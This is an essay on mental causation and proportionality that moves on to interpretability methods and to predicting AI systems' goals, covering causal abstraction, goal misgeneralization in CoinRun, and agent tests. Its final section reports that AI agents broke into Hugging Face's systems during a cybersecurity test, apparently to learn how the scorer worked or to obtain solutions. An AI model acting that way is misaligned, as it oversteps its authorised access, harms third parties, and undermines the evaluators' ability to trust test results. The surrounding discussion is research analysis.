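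If "cause" means "difference-maker", this version of exclusion is false, as Jäger agrees in a note. The monkey's firing pattern was sufficient for its reaching, and its intention made the difference. But the critic doesn't accept that making a difference is all there is to being a cause. To answer him, we need reason to think that a sufficient neural state doesn't make the pain irrelevant and that having both isn't an objectionable kind of overdetermination.

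Yablo's example of red and scarlet provides the reason, since a sufficient shade doesn't make redness irrelevant. Harbecke refers to Karen Bennett (2003) for the assurance, and List and Menzies make a similar point. With two snipers, we can ask whether the victim would have died if only the first had fired, and whether the victim would have died if only the second had. The answer to both questions is yes, which is what makes the death overdetermined. With the pain and B, one of these questions makes no sense. We can't ask whether the woman would have winced if she had been in B without pain, because, given supervenience, nobody can be in B without being in pain. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* cites Sara Bernstein's argument that causes at different levels can still overdetermine an effect, but the pain and B are clearly not like the snipers.

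### Whether causal power drains away

Another objection to the exclusion principle is that it applies at lower levels too. If the pain loses its causal power to B because it depends on B, then B should lose its power to the molecules it depends on, and the molecules should lose theirs to the atoms. Ned Block argued in "Do Causal Powers Drain Away?" (2003) that if there is no lowest level, each level would lose its causal power to the one below, and nothing would cause anything. If there is a lowest level, all causal power is there, and neural states have no more of it than mental states do. Either way, Kim's argument does not single out the mind. It would also be strange if we had to settle a question in particle physics before we could say whether aspirin relieves headaches.

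Kim replied that his argument concerns properties of the same thing. The pain and B both belong to the woman, whereas molecules are only parts of her, and wholes can do things that their parts can't. A ten-kilogram table can break a scale that would support any one of its atoms. He added that causal power doesn't drain away where a higher-level property is identical to a lower-level one. A defender of Block can answer that having molecules arranged in a certain way is also a property of the woman, and that B could probably have come about with a slightly different arrangement. If so, B isn't identical to that property, which then competes with B as a cause. The dispute continues in a 2024 article by Holubenko, which examines Block's main objections to the exclusion argument and concludes that none of them resolves the contradictions that Kim pointed out.

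Drainage is a more serious problem for Jackson and Pettit than for Yablo. Programming requires some efficacious property to produce the effect, so if only the lowest-level properties are efficacious and there is no lowest level, no property programs for anything. They can avoid this by using the relative sense of efficacy, in which neural properties are efficacious relative to mental ones. But then their concession that content isn't efficacious means only that content is at a higher level than neurons. Yablo doesn't need a lowest level, because on his view a cause doesn't lose its power to the larger states that include it.

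### Why wide content is a harder case

The replies so far assume that a mental state's realizer guarantees it, as B guarantees pain. N doesn't guarantee that Oscar wants water, so N isn't related to that desire as scarlet is to red.

The exclusion principle that List and Menzies discuss applies only when one property supervenes on the other, so strictly speaking it does not apply to wide content, which does not supervene on N. But the critic can use the version that mentions only simultaneous sufficient causes, and N is a sufficient cause of the movement if anything is.

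The best defense of pain against that principle isn't available for the desire for water. Oscar could have been in N without wanting water, and he would still have reached, as his twin does. If he had wanted water without being in N, he would often still have reached, since a chemist in a different neural state also reaches for water. The same two things are true of the snipers: each would have fired without the other, with the same result. N and the desire for water aren't as independent as the snipers, because Oscar can't want water without being in some suitable internal state. But the simple argument that there is no real overdetermination in the case of pain fails here.

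A larger state that includes Oscar's history and surroundings guarantees his desire, but this doesn't answer the exclusion argument either. The state that threatens to exclude the desire is N, which is sufficient for the movement without that history or those surroundings.

List and Menzies's account seems at first to easily support the causal relevance of wide content. In the most similar situations in which Oscar doesn't want water, he isn't thirsty or would rather have juice. Situations in which he has lived on a planet without water are far less similar. So if he hadn't wanted water, he wouldn't have reached, and his desire makes a difference. The exact state of his neurons doesn't, because he would still have reached if that state had been slightly different.

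But being *overloaded and in Paris* also makes a difference to the elevator's staying still, because if it hadn't been overloaded and in Paris, it would have been in Paris with fewer people in it, and it would have moved. As with the box, an irrelevant detail is included because the situations that would show it to be irrelevant are too remote to count. Jäger's stricter account rules out the city, since an overloaded elevator elsewhere would also have stayed still. But it seems to rule out the water too. If Oscar had wanted lemonade and believed that the glass contained lemonade, he would still have reached, so wanting water and believing that the glass contains water isn't required.

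### Holding the brain state fixed

Experimenters usually find out whether one thing causes another by changing the first and seeing what happens to the second. Woodward's theory of causation, *interventionism*, starts from this practice. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention on X must affect Y only through X. Giving patients a drug along with better food, for example, isn't an intervention on the drug alone.

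Michael Baumgartner argued in 2009 that this theory leads back to exclusion. Anything that changes a woman's pain also changes her neural state, because the pain supervenes on it. The neural state affects whether she winces, but not by way of the pain. So nothing we do to her pain counts as an intervention on it, and the theory implies that pain doesn't cause winces. Holding her neural state fixed doesn't solve the problem, because then we can't change her pain at all.

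Woodward replied that the requirement to hold other factors fixed makes sense only for factors that can vary independently. A drug trial controls for better food because patients could have had the food without the drug. But someone testing whether heating a gas raises its pressure doesn't try to keep the motion of its molecules the same, because heating the gas *is* changing their motion. He therefore amended his definition of an intervention so that intervening on a property may also change whatever the property supervenes on.

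Baumgartner answered that the amended theory allows mental causation without giving us evidence for it. Every permitted intervention changes both the pain and the neural state, so an experiment would come out the same whether the pain caused the wince or merely accompanied its cause. Woodward can respond that if no intervention could reveal a difference, it is unclear what difference Baumgartner has in mind. Someone like Kim, who thinks of causation as production, will say the difference is whether the pain produces the wince.

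With wide content, we don't have to settle this, because we can do exactly what Baumgartner's requirement demands. We hold N fixed and change what Oscar wants by changing his history. Let R be a state that Oscar is in when he isn't thirsty:

| Internal state | Liquid he grew up with | Does he want water? | Does he reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | H2O | Yes | Yes |
| N | XYZ | No | Yes |
| R | H2O | No | No |
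| R | XYZ | No | No |

His desire differs between the first two rows, but the movement doesn't. Between the first and third rows, his desire and the movement both differ, but so does his internal state. So wanting water makes no difference to the movement beyond the difference his internal state makes.

Eberhardt and colleagues' framework leads to the same conclusion. They require a cause variable to have *definite* effects, meaning that its effect doesn't depend on how we bring about a given value. Among the variables that do, they prefer the one that makes the fewest distinctions. Wanting water doesn't have definite effects. If we stop Oscar from wanting water by quenching his thirst, he doesn't reach, but if we do it by replacing the H2O in his past with XYZ, he does. Being in N or R has definite effects. If we add the chemist's internal state to the table, the best variable groups that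 state with N, and it still isn't defined in terms of water.

Woodward's amendment doesn't obviously help. We might say that N partly determines what Oscar wants, so an intervention on his desire may change N too. Some intervention on his desire would then change the movement, so the desire would be a cause. But being overloaded partly determines whether an elevator is overloaded and in Paris, so being overloaded and in Paris would be a cause for the same reason.

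This strongly supports what Jackson and Pettit already concede, that the wide part of content isn't efficacious in moving an arm. But we fill in the second row by assuming that causation is local, so that two men with the same nerve signals make the same movements. Nobody has observed a duplicate of Oscar on a planet with XYZ, so the table isn't independent experimental evidence. Burge accepts the assumption and still thinks that wide content explains behavior, so he learns nothing new from the table.

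It also doesn't follow that Oscar's history had nothing to do with his reaching. Suppose a woman who had a measles vaccine as a child meets someone with measles and stays well. If we keep her immune system the same but imagine that she got it by having measles, she still stays well. But the vaccine did protect her, by giving her that immune system. In the same way, drinking water as a child may be part of why Oscar is in N. This comparison supports the causal relevance of his history more than that of his desire, because the desire isn't an earlier event that put him in N.

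We can also reverse the test, as the invariance test does, by keeping the desire and the belief fixed and changing the brain. Oscar, the chemist and the child all reach, though someone who didn't recognize the water wouldn't. If a factor were irrelevant whenever changing it left the movement the same, N would be irrelevant too. The fixed-brain test never changes the realizer, so it can't show whether the desire programs for the movement.

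## Tests for high-level causes inside trained networks

Some of the comparisons that philosophers make in imagination have experimental counterparts in machine learning. Nobody can put Oscar's brain into state N on request, change one detail, and see whether he still reaches, but researchers can do this kind of experiment on an artificial neural network, a computer program made up of layers of simple units. Each unit has an *activation*, a number that the program calculates from the activations in the layer before it, using weights adjusted during training. Anyone with access to the program can read any activation, replace it, and see what happens to the output.

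### Causal feature learning

One of them starts from the problem of what it is about an image that causes a response. An image consists of thousands of pixels, but a driver stops because the light is red, not because of any particular pixel. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, propose a rule for finding such features. For each possible image, we ask how probable the response would be if someone produced that image. We then group two images together if and only if these probabilities are the same. In symbols, low-level states x₁ and x₂ belong together when

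P(E | do(x₁)) = P(E | do(x₂))

where "do(x)" means that someone intervenes to bring about x. The high-level cause is the group to which the state belongs.

The rule concerns states that someone brings about rather than merely observes. In Chalupka and colleagues' example, one coin toss decides whether an image contains a vertical bar, and a second decides whether it contains a horizontal bar. The horizontal bar makes a certain behavior more likely. The vertical bar doesn't, but the coin result that produces it also makes the behavior more likely by another route, so both bars predict the behavior equally well. Drawing a vertical bar by hand doesn't change the coin result or make the behavior more likely, so the rule ignores the vertical bar.

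Suppose a system has four low-level states, and producing them gives an effect these probabilities:

| State | Original probability | Probability after one change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the original probabilities, the rule merges states 1 and 2 into a high-level state A, and states 3 and 4 into B. The effect has a probability of 0.9 whether we bring about A through state 1 or state 2. So the variable with values A and B has definite effects, in the sense that Eberhardt and colleagues require of a cause variable.

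Four of the fifteen ways to sort four states into groups give definite effects. We can keep all the states separate, merge only 1 and 2, merge only 3 and 4, or merge both pairs. Merging both pairs gives the coarsest sorting, and the other three are subdivisions of it. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that with finitely many states, exactly one sorting is the coarsest with definite effects, so the rule always gives a single answer.

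Now suppose that state 2 gives the effect a probability of only 0.6. If we still merge it with state 1, the probability that A gives the effect depends on how we bring A about. It is 0.75 if we produce the two states equally often, and 0.87 if we produce state 1 nine times out of ten. The rule therefore keeps states 1 and 2 apart and merges only 3 and 4. It would keep states 1 and 2 apart even if state 2 gave the effect a probability of 0.89, so anyone who applies the rule to real measurements has to decide how small a difference to ignore.

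### An account of proportionality based on this rule

The rule closely resembles Yablo's requirement, and *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* explains why. Having definite effects is Yablo's condition that a cause be enough for its effect, restated in terms of probabilities. The paper defines a proportional cause variable as one that has definite effects and has no coarser version with definite effects.

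In the example with four states, this selects the variable with values A and B. In Sophie's case, we can start with every hue on the color wheel. Each red hue makes her peck and no other hue does, so the proportional variable is whether the patch is red. "Scarlet or cyan", which Franklin-Hall used to challenge Woodward, also has definite effects, but it isn't selected because "red or not red" is a coarser version of it. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails at the first step, because she pecks at a crimson patch but not a green one, and neither is scarlet.

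The paper also gives a reason to prefer the coarser variable. If a variable with definite effects is a cause, then every subdivision of it is also a cause with definite effects, but the converse doesn't hold. So the claim that the patch's being red or not makes a difference to pecking entails the same claim about scarlet and cyan, crimson and amber, and any other pair of a red shade and a non-red color, but none of those claims entails the one about red. This is a better reason than convenience, although it depends on taking "X causes Y" to imply that X has definite effects on Y, which the paper stipulates.

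The result still depends on which low-level states we start with. If we also include whether Sophie has been given food, "not red" no longer has a definite effect, because she pecks in some non-red situations and not in others. The coarsest variable with definite effects then has a value that amounts to "red or food", which is the start of the list that Franklin-Hall complained about.

### Swapping activations

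Causal feature learning constructs a variable from its effects. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks usually work in the other direction, by proposing a high-level variable and testing whether the network has anything that behaves like it. The theory behind these tests is *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2025, illustrate it with a task about shapes. The input is a row of four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is "false". The test has four steps:

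1. *Propose a high-level model.* An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair matches, and then whether the two answers agree.
2. *Guess where the network does this.* The network has eight units in its first hidden layer. The hypothesis is that the first four hold the answer about the first pair, and the other four hold the answer about the second.
3. *Swap activations between two inputs.* Give the network a triangle, a triangle, a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the output is "false". Then give it a square and three triangles, where the first pair doesn't match. Finally, run the first input again, but replace the activations of the first four units with those from the second input.
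4. *Compare the network with the model.* In the algorithm, changing the first answer from "match" to "no match" makes the two answers agree, so the output becomes "true". The network passes if its output also becomes "true".

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee 2026) describes this score as a graded measure of how faithful the high-level model is to the network. The shapes task has 81 possible inputs, and so 6,561 ordered pairs to swap between. The network passes every test because Geiger and colleagues chose its weights by hand to carry out the algorithm. When a network learns the same task from examples, looking at its weights doesn't reveal whether it uses the algorithm, so the swaps are informative.

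A high score can be less impressive than it sounds, because even units with no influence on the output would score about 56%. Swapping their activations would leave the network's answer unchanged, and the algorithm also predicts no change for the five out of nine pairs of inputs where the first pair of shapes has the same status in both inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore concentrates on pairs for which the swap changes the output.

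Results for networks that learn from examples can also be partial. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) compared BERT, a language network, with an algorithm for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The algorithm first works out how two words are related, as "dog" is to "animal", and then accounts for any negation. The researchers tried 36 places in the network and picked the most promising. There, BERT behaved like the algorithm on four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which the researchers had found by searching for examples on which the two agreed. This is evidence that BERT did something like the algorithm in some cases, but not that it did so in general.

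Both defenses of content have a parallel here. A matching pair can consist of two triangles, two squares or two pentagons, and a trained network may have different activations for each. If swapping in any of them has the same effect on the output, the answer "match" passes something like Jackson and Pettit's invariance test, since the effect doesn't depend on how the answer is realized. Geiger and colleagues show that we can get a high-level model from a network by ignoring some units, combining others into one variable, and treating different activations as the same value. They connect this last operation with Yablo's pigeon.

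However, the score doesn't favor the coarser variable as Yablo's requirement does. A second algorithm that records *which* two shapes are in the first pair, and checks only later whether they match, predicts the same output after every swap and so gets the same score. In Yablo's terms, a high score is evidence that the proposed variable is enough for the output, but not that all of its detail is required.

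### When any algorithm fits

Networks rarely keep each piece of information in its own group of units, so researchers use a mapping to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of them, and convert the result back. They usually train the mapping to maximize the score, which Asiaee notes has made swaps practical in large language models. The mapping also has to give each high-level variable its own block of coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that without separate blocks, agreement between the two models doesn't show where in the network a variable is represented.

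Most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
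- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations or other would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network already solves the task.

Because of the last assumption, "any algorithm" means any algorithm that gives the right outputs. The theorem still implies that we can't use swaps with unrestricted mappings to learn how a network compares shapes, which is what the swaps were supposed to reveal. Roughly, every input produces distinct activations, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that lead to the required output.

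Experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on a version of the shapes task that uses numbers. The scores for the obvious algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer with linear mappings, but were close to perfect in every layer with flexible non-linear ones. Even when the network's weights were still random, the most flexible mapping scored over 80%.

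They found the same with language models that had between 31 and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as one in which Kristi and Juana find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the answer is "Juana". The two smallest models never learned to do this, yet flexible mappings matched the algorithm to models of every size, and scored 100% on models with random weights. These results go beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover models that fail the task.

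In these cases the success probably comes from the mapping rather than the network. A book that assigned a weather forecast to every pattern of tea leaves would be right about last year if its author had looked up last year's weather, but testing it on new days would show that the leaves don't predict the weather. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mapping on names that were not in its training data, the score was low.

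This resembles the worry that a property can too easily count as programming for an effect. The property of containing boiling water and having a blue label passed the invariance test, and here too the test is weak because we can choose any property or mapping we like. But the label is an irrelevant addition to a genuine cause, whereas a network with random weights may contain no genuine cause of the proposed kind. Testing new cases reveals an overfitted mapping, but it doesn't reveal that the label is irrelevant, because the next flask with boiling water and a blue label will also crack.

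Restricting mappings to linear ones plays roughly the role that naturalness plays for Yablo, and it is just as hard to justify. Sutter and colleagues followed their largest language model through training. It began to master the task at about step 3,000. The scores of linear mappings rose roughly in line with its performance, while the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly from the start, which makes the linear scores look more trustworthy. But linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also contribute something that the model lacks. Sutter and colleagues recommend them only where there is reason to think that the network encodes the feature linearly.

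*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but adds that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable of this kind in a large pretrained language model. Linear mappings can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them link causally unrelated features that together imitate the proposed variable. One such mapping made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural.

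### Copies in different environments

Suppose researchers avoid all these problems. They find a feature in a household robot's network that they label "wants water", and it passes their tests on new inputs with a simple mapping. The robot goes to the tap when they swap the feature in and stays where it is when they swap it out. This is good evidence that an internal feature causes the robot to go to the tap.

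Suppose a network with the same weights runs an identical robot on Twin Earth. Given the same inputs, it has the same activations and outputs, and every swap has the same result. So the two networks get the same score. We know this without an experiment because the score depends only on the inputs, activations, outputs and proposed model. The scores might differ if we tested each network on the inputs its own robot met, but not if we tested both on the same inputs.

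If the Twin Earth robot is a copy that has just arrived, perhaps its state is still about water, as Oscar's would be after a night on a spaceship. For a proper twin, we can imagine that engineers on Twin Earth trained the network there, on data that matched the Earth data bit for bit. Then, if the networks' states have wide content at all, one is about water and the other about XYZ. But the label "wants water" plays no part in the test, since every swap would have had the same result if the researchers had labeled the feature "wants twater".

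We could include the environment in the causal model. Geiger and colleagues discuss an example in which a restaurant's food, service, noise and ambiance influence what a reviewer writes, and a network then judges whether the review is positive. One causal model covers the restaurant, the review and the network, so we can ask how much bad service affects the network's judgment. So something in the world can cause what a network does. But bad service affects the judgment only through the text of the review, so if we imagine better service and keep the review the same, the judgment doesn't change. And the quality of the service is a fact about the restaurant, not the content of a state inside the network.

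Chalupka and colleagues' method also keeps the surroundings fixed. Their interventions change an image's pixels but not the hidden conditions that generated it. This is right for finding out which features of the image matter, but it means the method never compares a thinker with its twin.

If we made that comparison, the merging rule would put the twins in one group, for the same reason that the table of Oscar's brain states counted against wide content. A defender of program explanation would instead want to take several networks that differ internally but all want water, and see whether they all go and get some. Swaps within a single network can't test this, because they change its activations but not its weights or history.

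## Predicting an AI system's actions from goals about its environment

Suppose researchers found that several internally different networks all had the goal of getting water, and saw each of them go to the tap. They would expect another network with that goal to go there too. People routinely predict one another this way, and Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, expects us to do the same with AI systems. He thinks we can hardly understand such a system without knowing its goals and how it represents the world, just as we need to know a person's desires and beliefs to understand them.

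Knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to predict its actions, because a network that represents an earthquake or a war might be trying to cause it or only expecting it. He uses "goal" broadly enough that a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees, which lets him avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds. The word has the same sense below.

### Explanation and prediction

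We can predict an effect from a property that doesn't explain it. For example, if we know that a coin is a quarter, we can predict that Dretske's vending machine will accept it. So even someone who thinks wide content is causally idle can predict a robot's trips to the tap from its goal of getting water, as long as the goal and the trips are correlated.

Explaining a correlation helps us predict whether it will continue to hold. For example, someone who knows why a vending machine accepts quarters also knows that it will accept a good counterfeit and reject a quarter made of a lighter metal.

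On Jackson and Pettit's account, a robot's wanting water and believing that the tap supplies it make it likely that the robot is in some internal state that will take it to the tap, so we can predict that it will go without knowing how its network works. But the prediction depends on our being right about the goal. Suppose we are 90% sure that the robot has the goal, and that robots with the goal go to a visible tap 95% of the time. The chance that it goes is then at least 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. Program explanation justifies relying on the 95% without knowing the mechanism, as long as conditions stay the same. We need other evidence to support the 90%, and to judge whether the 95% will hold in a house with a different kind of tap.

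Predicting from goals can also be circular. For a functionalist, wanting water is partly being in a state that leads to getting water in ordinary conditions. If we attribute the goal only because the robot has always gone to the tap, then using the goal to predict that it will go again adds nothing to the record of its trips. The goal is useful if it also supports predictions about new cases, such as that the robot will go to the well when the tap is dry, though the record is weaker evidence for those predictions.

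Yablo's requirement supports predictions that still hold when the realizer changes. If the robot would go to the tap however its network realized the goal, its owner can retrain the network and still make the same prediction, as long as the goal remains. A prediction based on exact activations might fail after one update. But comparing realizers doesn't show whether the goal remains after retraining.

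### Two goals that usually coincide

Suppose an AI system plays 1,000 episodes of a video game. In 950 of them a coin lies at the foot of the right-hand wall, and in the other 50 it lies somewhere else. The system seeks the coin and always reaches it. An observer who thinks it wants to reach the wall will correctly predict where it goes in 95% of the episodes. If the coin is away from the wall in half of the next 1,000 episodes, the observer will be right only 50% of the time, though the system hasn't changed. The observer's success rate depends on the mix of episodes as well as on the system.

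The 950 episodes also give him no help in choosing between the goals. Suppose that a system with either goal heads for it 90% of the time and, when the coin and the wall are apart, heads for the other one 10% of the time. When they are together, both hypotheses predict the same thing, so nothing that happens can favor either. When they are apart, a trip to the coin is nine times as likely if the system wants the coin. After *k* such trips and none to the wall:

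odds for the coin = initial odds × 9<sup>*k*</sup>

If the observer initially thought the wall was 100 times as likely as the coin to be the system's goal, three trips to the coin would leave him favoring the coin by about 7 to 1. Those three episodes provide more evidence about the goal than the other 950 combined.

A similar problem arises in training. Let the reward be 1 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise, and compare two *policies*, or rules for choosing actions. One always goes to the wall and gets an average reward of 0.95. The other seeks the coin but fails 8% of the time, wherever the coin is, and averages 0.92. Training that maximizes average reward will select the policy that ignores the coin.

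*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that if the situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy can be approximately optimal by the usual standard of average reward. It proposes instead minimizing the largest *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the best reward available. In the invented case, the policy that goes to the wall has a regret of 1 whenever the coin is elsewhere, however rarely that happens, while the regret of the policy that seeks the coin is never more than 0.08. The proof that this method is robust applies to idealized training. In experiments, existing versions did better than maximizing the average but sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

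### The CoinRun experiments

The invented case simplifies an experiment that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The experiment used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained system still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

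Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. To infer which reward function R a system is pursuing from its path τ through a level, they use the rule

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) P(R)

In the original training levels, seeking the coin and heading for the end produce the same paths. The probability of a path given the goal, P(τ | R), is then the same for both, so seeing the paths doesn't change the observer's probabilities for the two goals.

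Heading for the end can mean moving right or moving toward a wall, and further tests favored moving right. The network's two parts also learned different proxies. The *actor*, which chose the moves, learned a direction, while the *critic*, which estimated future reward, learned a location. It may therefore be a mistake to assume that the network has a single goal.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so a system trained on the 1,000 invented episodes might well learn to seek the coin. The amount of variation needed differs between games, though. In a maze game where the target was cheese in the upper right corner, the system kept using location as a proxy until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and found that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of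 the level was enough for the system to find coins anywhere in the level.

Even a system that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) compared the standard trained system with a baseline that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right and moving down-right. The trained system did only 3.63% better, which could plausibly be because it avoids monsters and lava and doesn't get stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

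The ambiguity between coin and wall is more serious for prediction than the ambiguity between water and twater. If we don't know whether Oscar wants water or twater, we can still predict that he will reach for a clear liquid, because both desires lead to the same movement whenever things look the same to him. But the coin and the wall can look different to the system, so the two goals can lead it to different places. An account that defends wide content against Twin Earth cases doesn't by itself help us tell which goal the system has.

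### Whether the system would adapt

One way to tell a system's possible goals apart is to change what its actions achieve. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count something as an agent, roughly, if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

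Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The chance of getting the cheese is:

- 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right;
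- 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30 if it chooses left.

A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that just wants to set off to the right will both choose right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the figures for left and right swap, and the mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left once it has learned about the change. The same is true if the cheese stays put but the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. The other mouse will keep choosing right in both cases.

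The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for example over repeated trials. This makes the test awkward for trained networks, which usually stop training before people use them. Kenton and colleagues accept that most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward) are not agents on their definition. The policy together with its training process is an agent, because retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy. Similarly, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, a thermostat would go on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known.

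In CoinRun, the trained system didn't adapt when the coin moved, but moving the coin during training produced a different policy. So the system may be "for" getting coins, but its next action will be to go right. The training process's goal explains why the policy exists, much as Dretske's electrician explains the thermostat's wiring, but predicting the policy's actions from that goal gave the wrong result.

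Language models are a harder case because they can respond to a change described in the prompt without further training. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on grids presented as text, in which it had to move one square at a time to a goal square. In one version, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key it needed and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Another version had a key but no door, so the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs.

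This is a kind of adaptation test, and the model largely passed it. But in the version without a door, 75% of its unnecessary moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. "It wants to reach the goal square" is a good first description of the model, but it doesn't predict these details.

### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

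Even if we know exactly what a system is trying to do, we may not know what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe an AI system that recommends one of two treatments and aims for as many successes as possible. The patients fall into five equally common groups that respond differently to the treatments. Observers know how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure, but they can't tell which group a patient belongs to.

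Some patients will now also take a second drug that makes everyone's blood pressure good. The system has to predict what the treatments will do for them, and at least two internal models fit everything that observers have seen:

| Group | Blood pressure before the drug | What works now | What works with the drug, on model 1 | What works with the drug, on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
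| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |

At present, treatment A works for two groups and B for three, so the system recommends B whichever model it has. With the drug, model 1 implies that B works for four groups and A for one, while model 2 implies that A works for four and B for two. The system will then recommend B if it has model 1 and A if it has model 2, but we can't tell from its past recommendations which it has.

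Bellot and colleagues prove when observers can rule out a recommendation. In this example, the smallest advantage that the system could see in B over A with the drug is

P(good pressure and success, given B) + P(good pressure and failure, given A) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

Because this is negative, the system might prefer A. The smallest possible advantage of A over B is −0.8, so it might also prefer B. If good blood pressure had been much more common, with the two probabilities at, say, 0.7 and 0.6, the sum would have been 0.3, and observers could have ruled out A. Roughly, they can predict what the system will do in a new condition if that condition was already common in the original environment. The result assumes that the system chooses optimally and correctly learned the effects of its actions there, so a less competent system might be even harder to predict.

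Looking inside the system could reveal what its behavior leaves open. Chalmers connects this with *radical interpretation*, the project of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter only facts about behavior, while David Lewis allowed all the facts about the person as a physical system. An AI developer is in a similar position to Lewis's interpreter, because they can read every number in the network. However, an interpreter who looked only at the network couldn't tell the Earth robot from its Twin Earth copy, so they would also need facts about the robot's surroundings and history to identify its wide goals.

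Arghal and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence. They first measured behavior in 3,000 runs, on grids of different sizes with different numbers of walls. The model chose the best move less often on larger and more crowded grids, but reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference. They then trained *probes*, small programs meant to extract information from a network's activations. The probes recovered a rough map, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal square, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Judging moves against the map is fairer, since a move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's map. However, the probes for the map were non-linear, so the earlier warning about flexible mappings applies here too.

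Behavioral measures of goal-directedness have also tried to separate goals from ability. According to Arghal and colleagues, Tom Everitt and others proposed a measure in 2025 that accounts for a system's capabilities, so that failing at a task doesn't automatically count as not pursuing it. Everitt's group found that language models' goal-directedness differs from their performance and is fairly consistent across tasks. Another measure, which Matt MacDermott and colleagues published in 2024, depends on how well a proposed goal predicts what a system does. It would give both goals the same score if it were computed only from the 950 episodes in which the coin is at the wall. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the behavioral approach also struggles with vaguely specified goals, uncertainty, and settings with several agents.

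### Understanding the scorer or finding the answers

It can be hard to tell which of two goals an AI system is pursuing. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated what the agents were after and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers.

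Both goals would lead an agent to search the same private data, so the search itself is not evidence for either. METR relied largely on the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. AI tools classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, so at least 86 must have had both tags. When the tools had to name a primary motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that the motives were often ambiguous and that nobody had time to check the classifications in detail.

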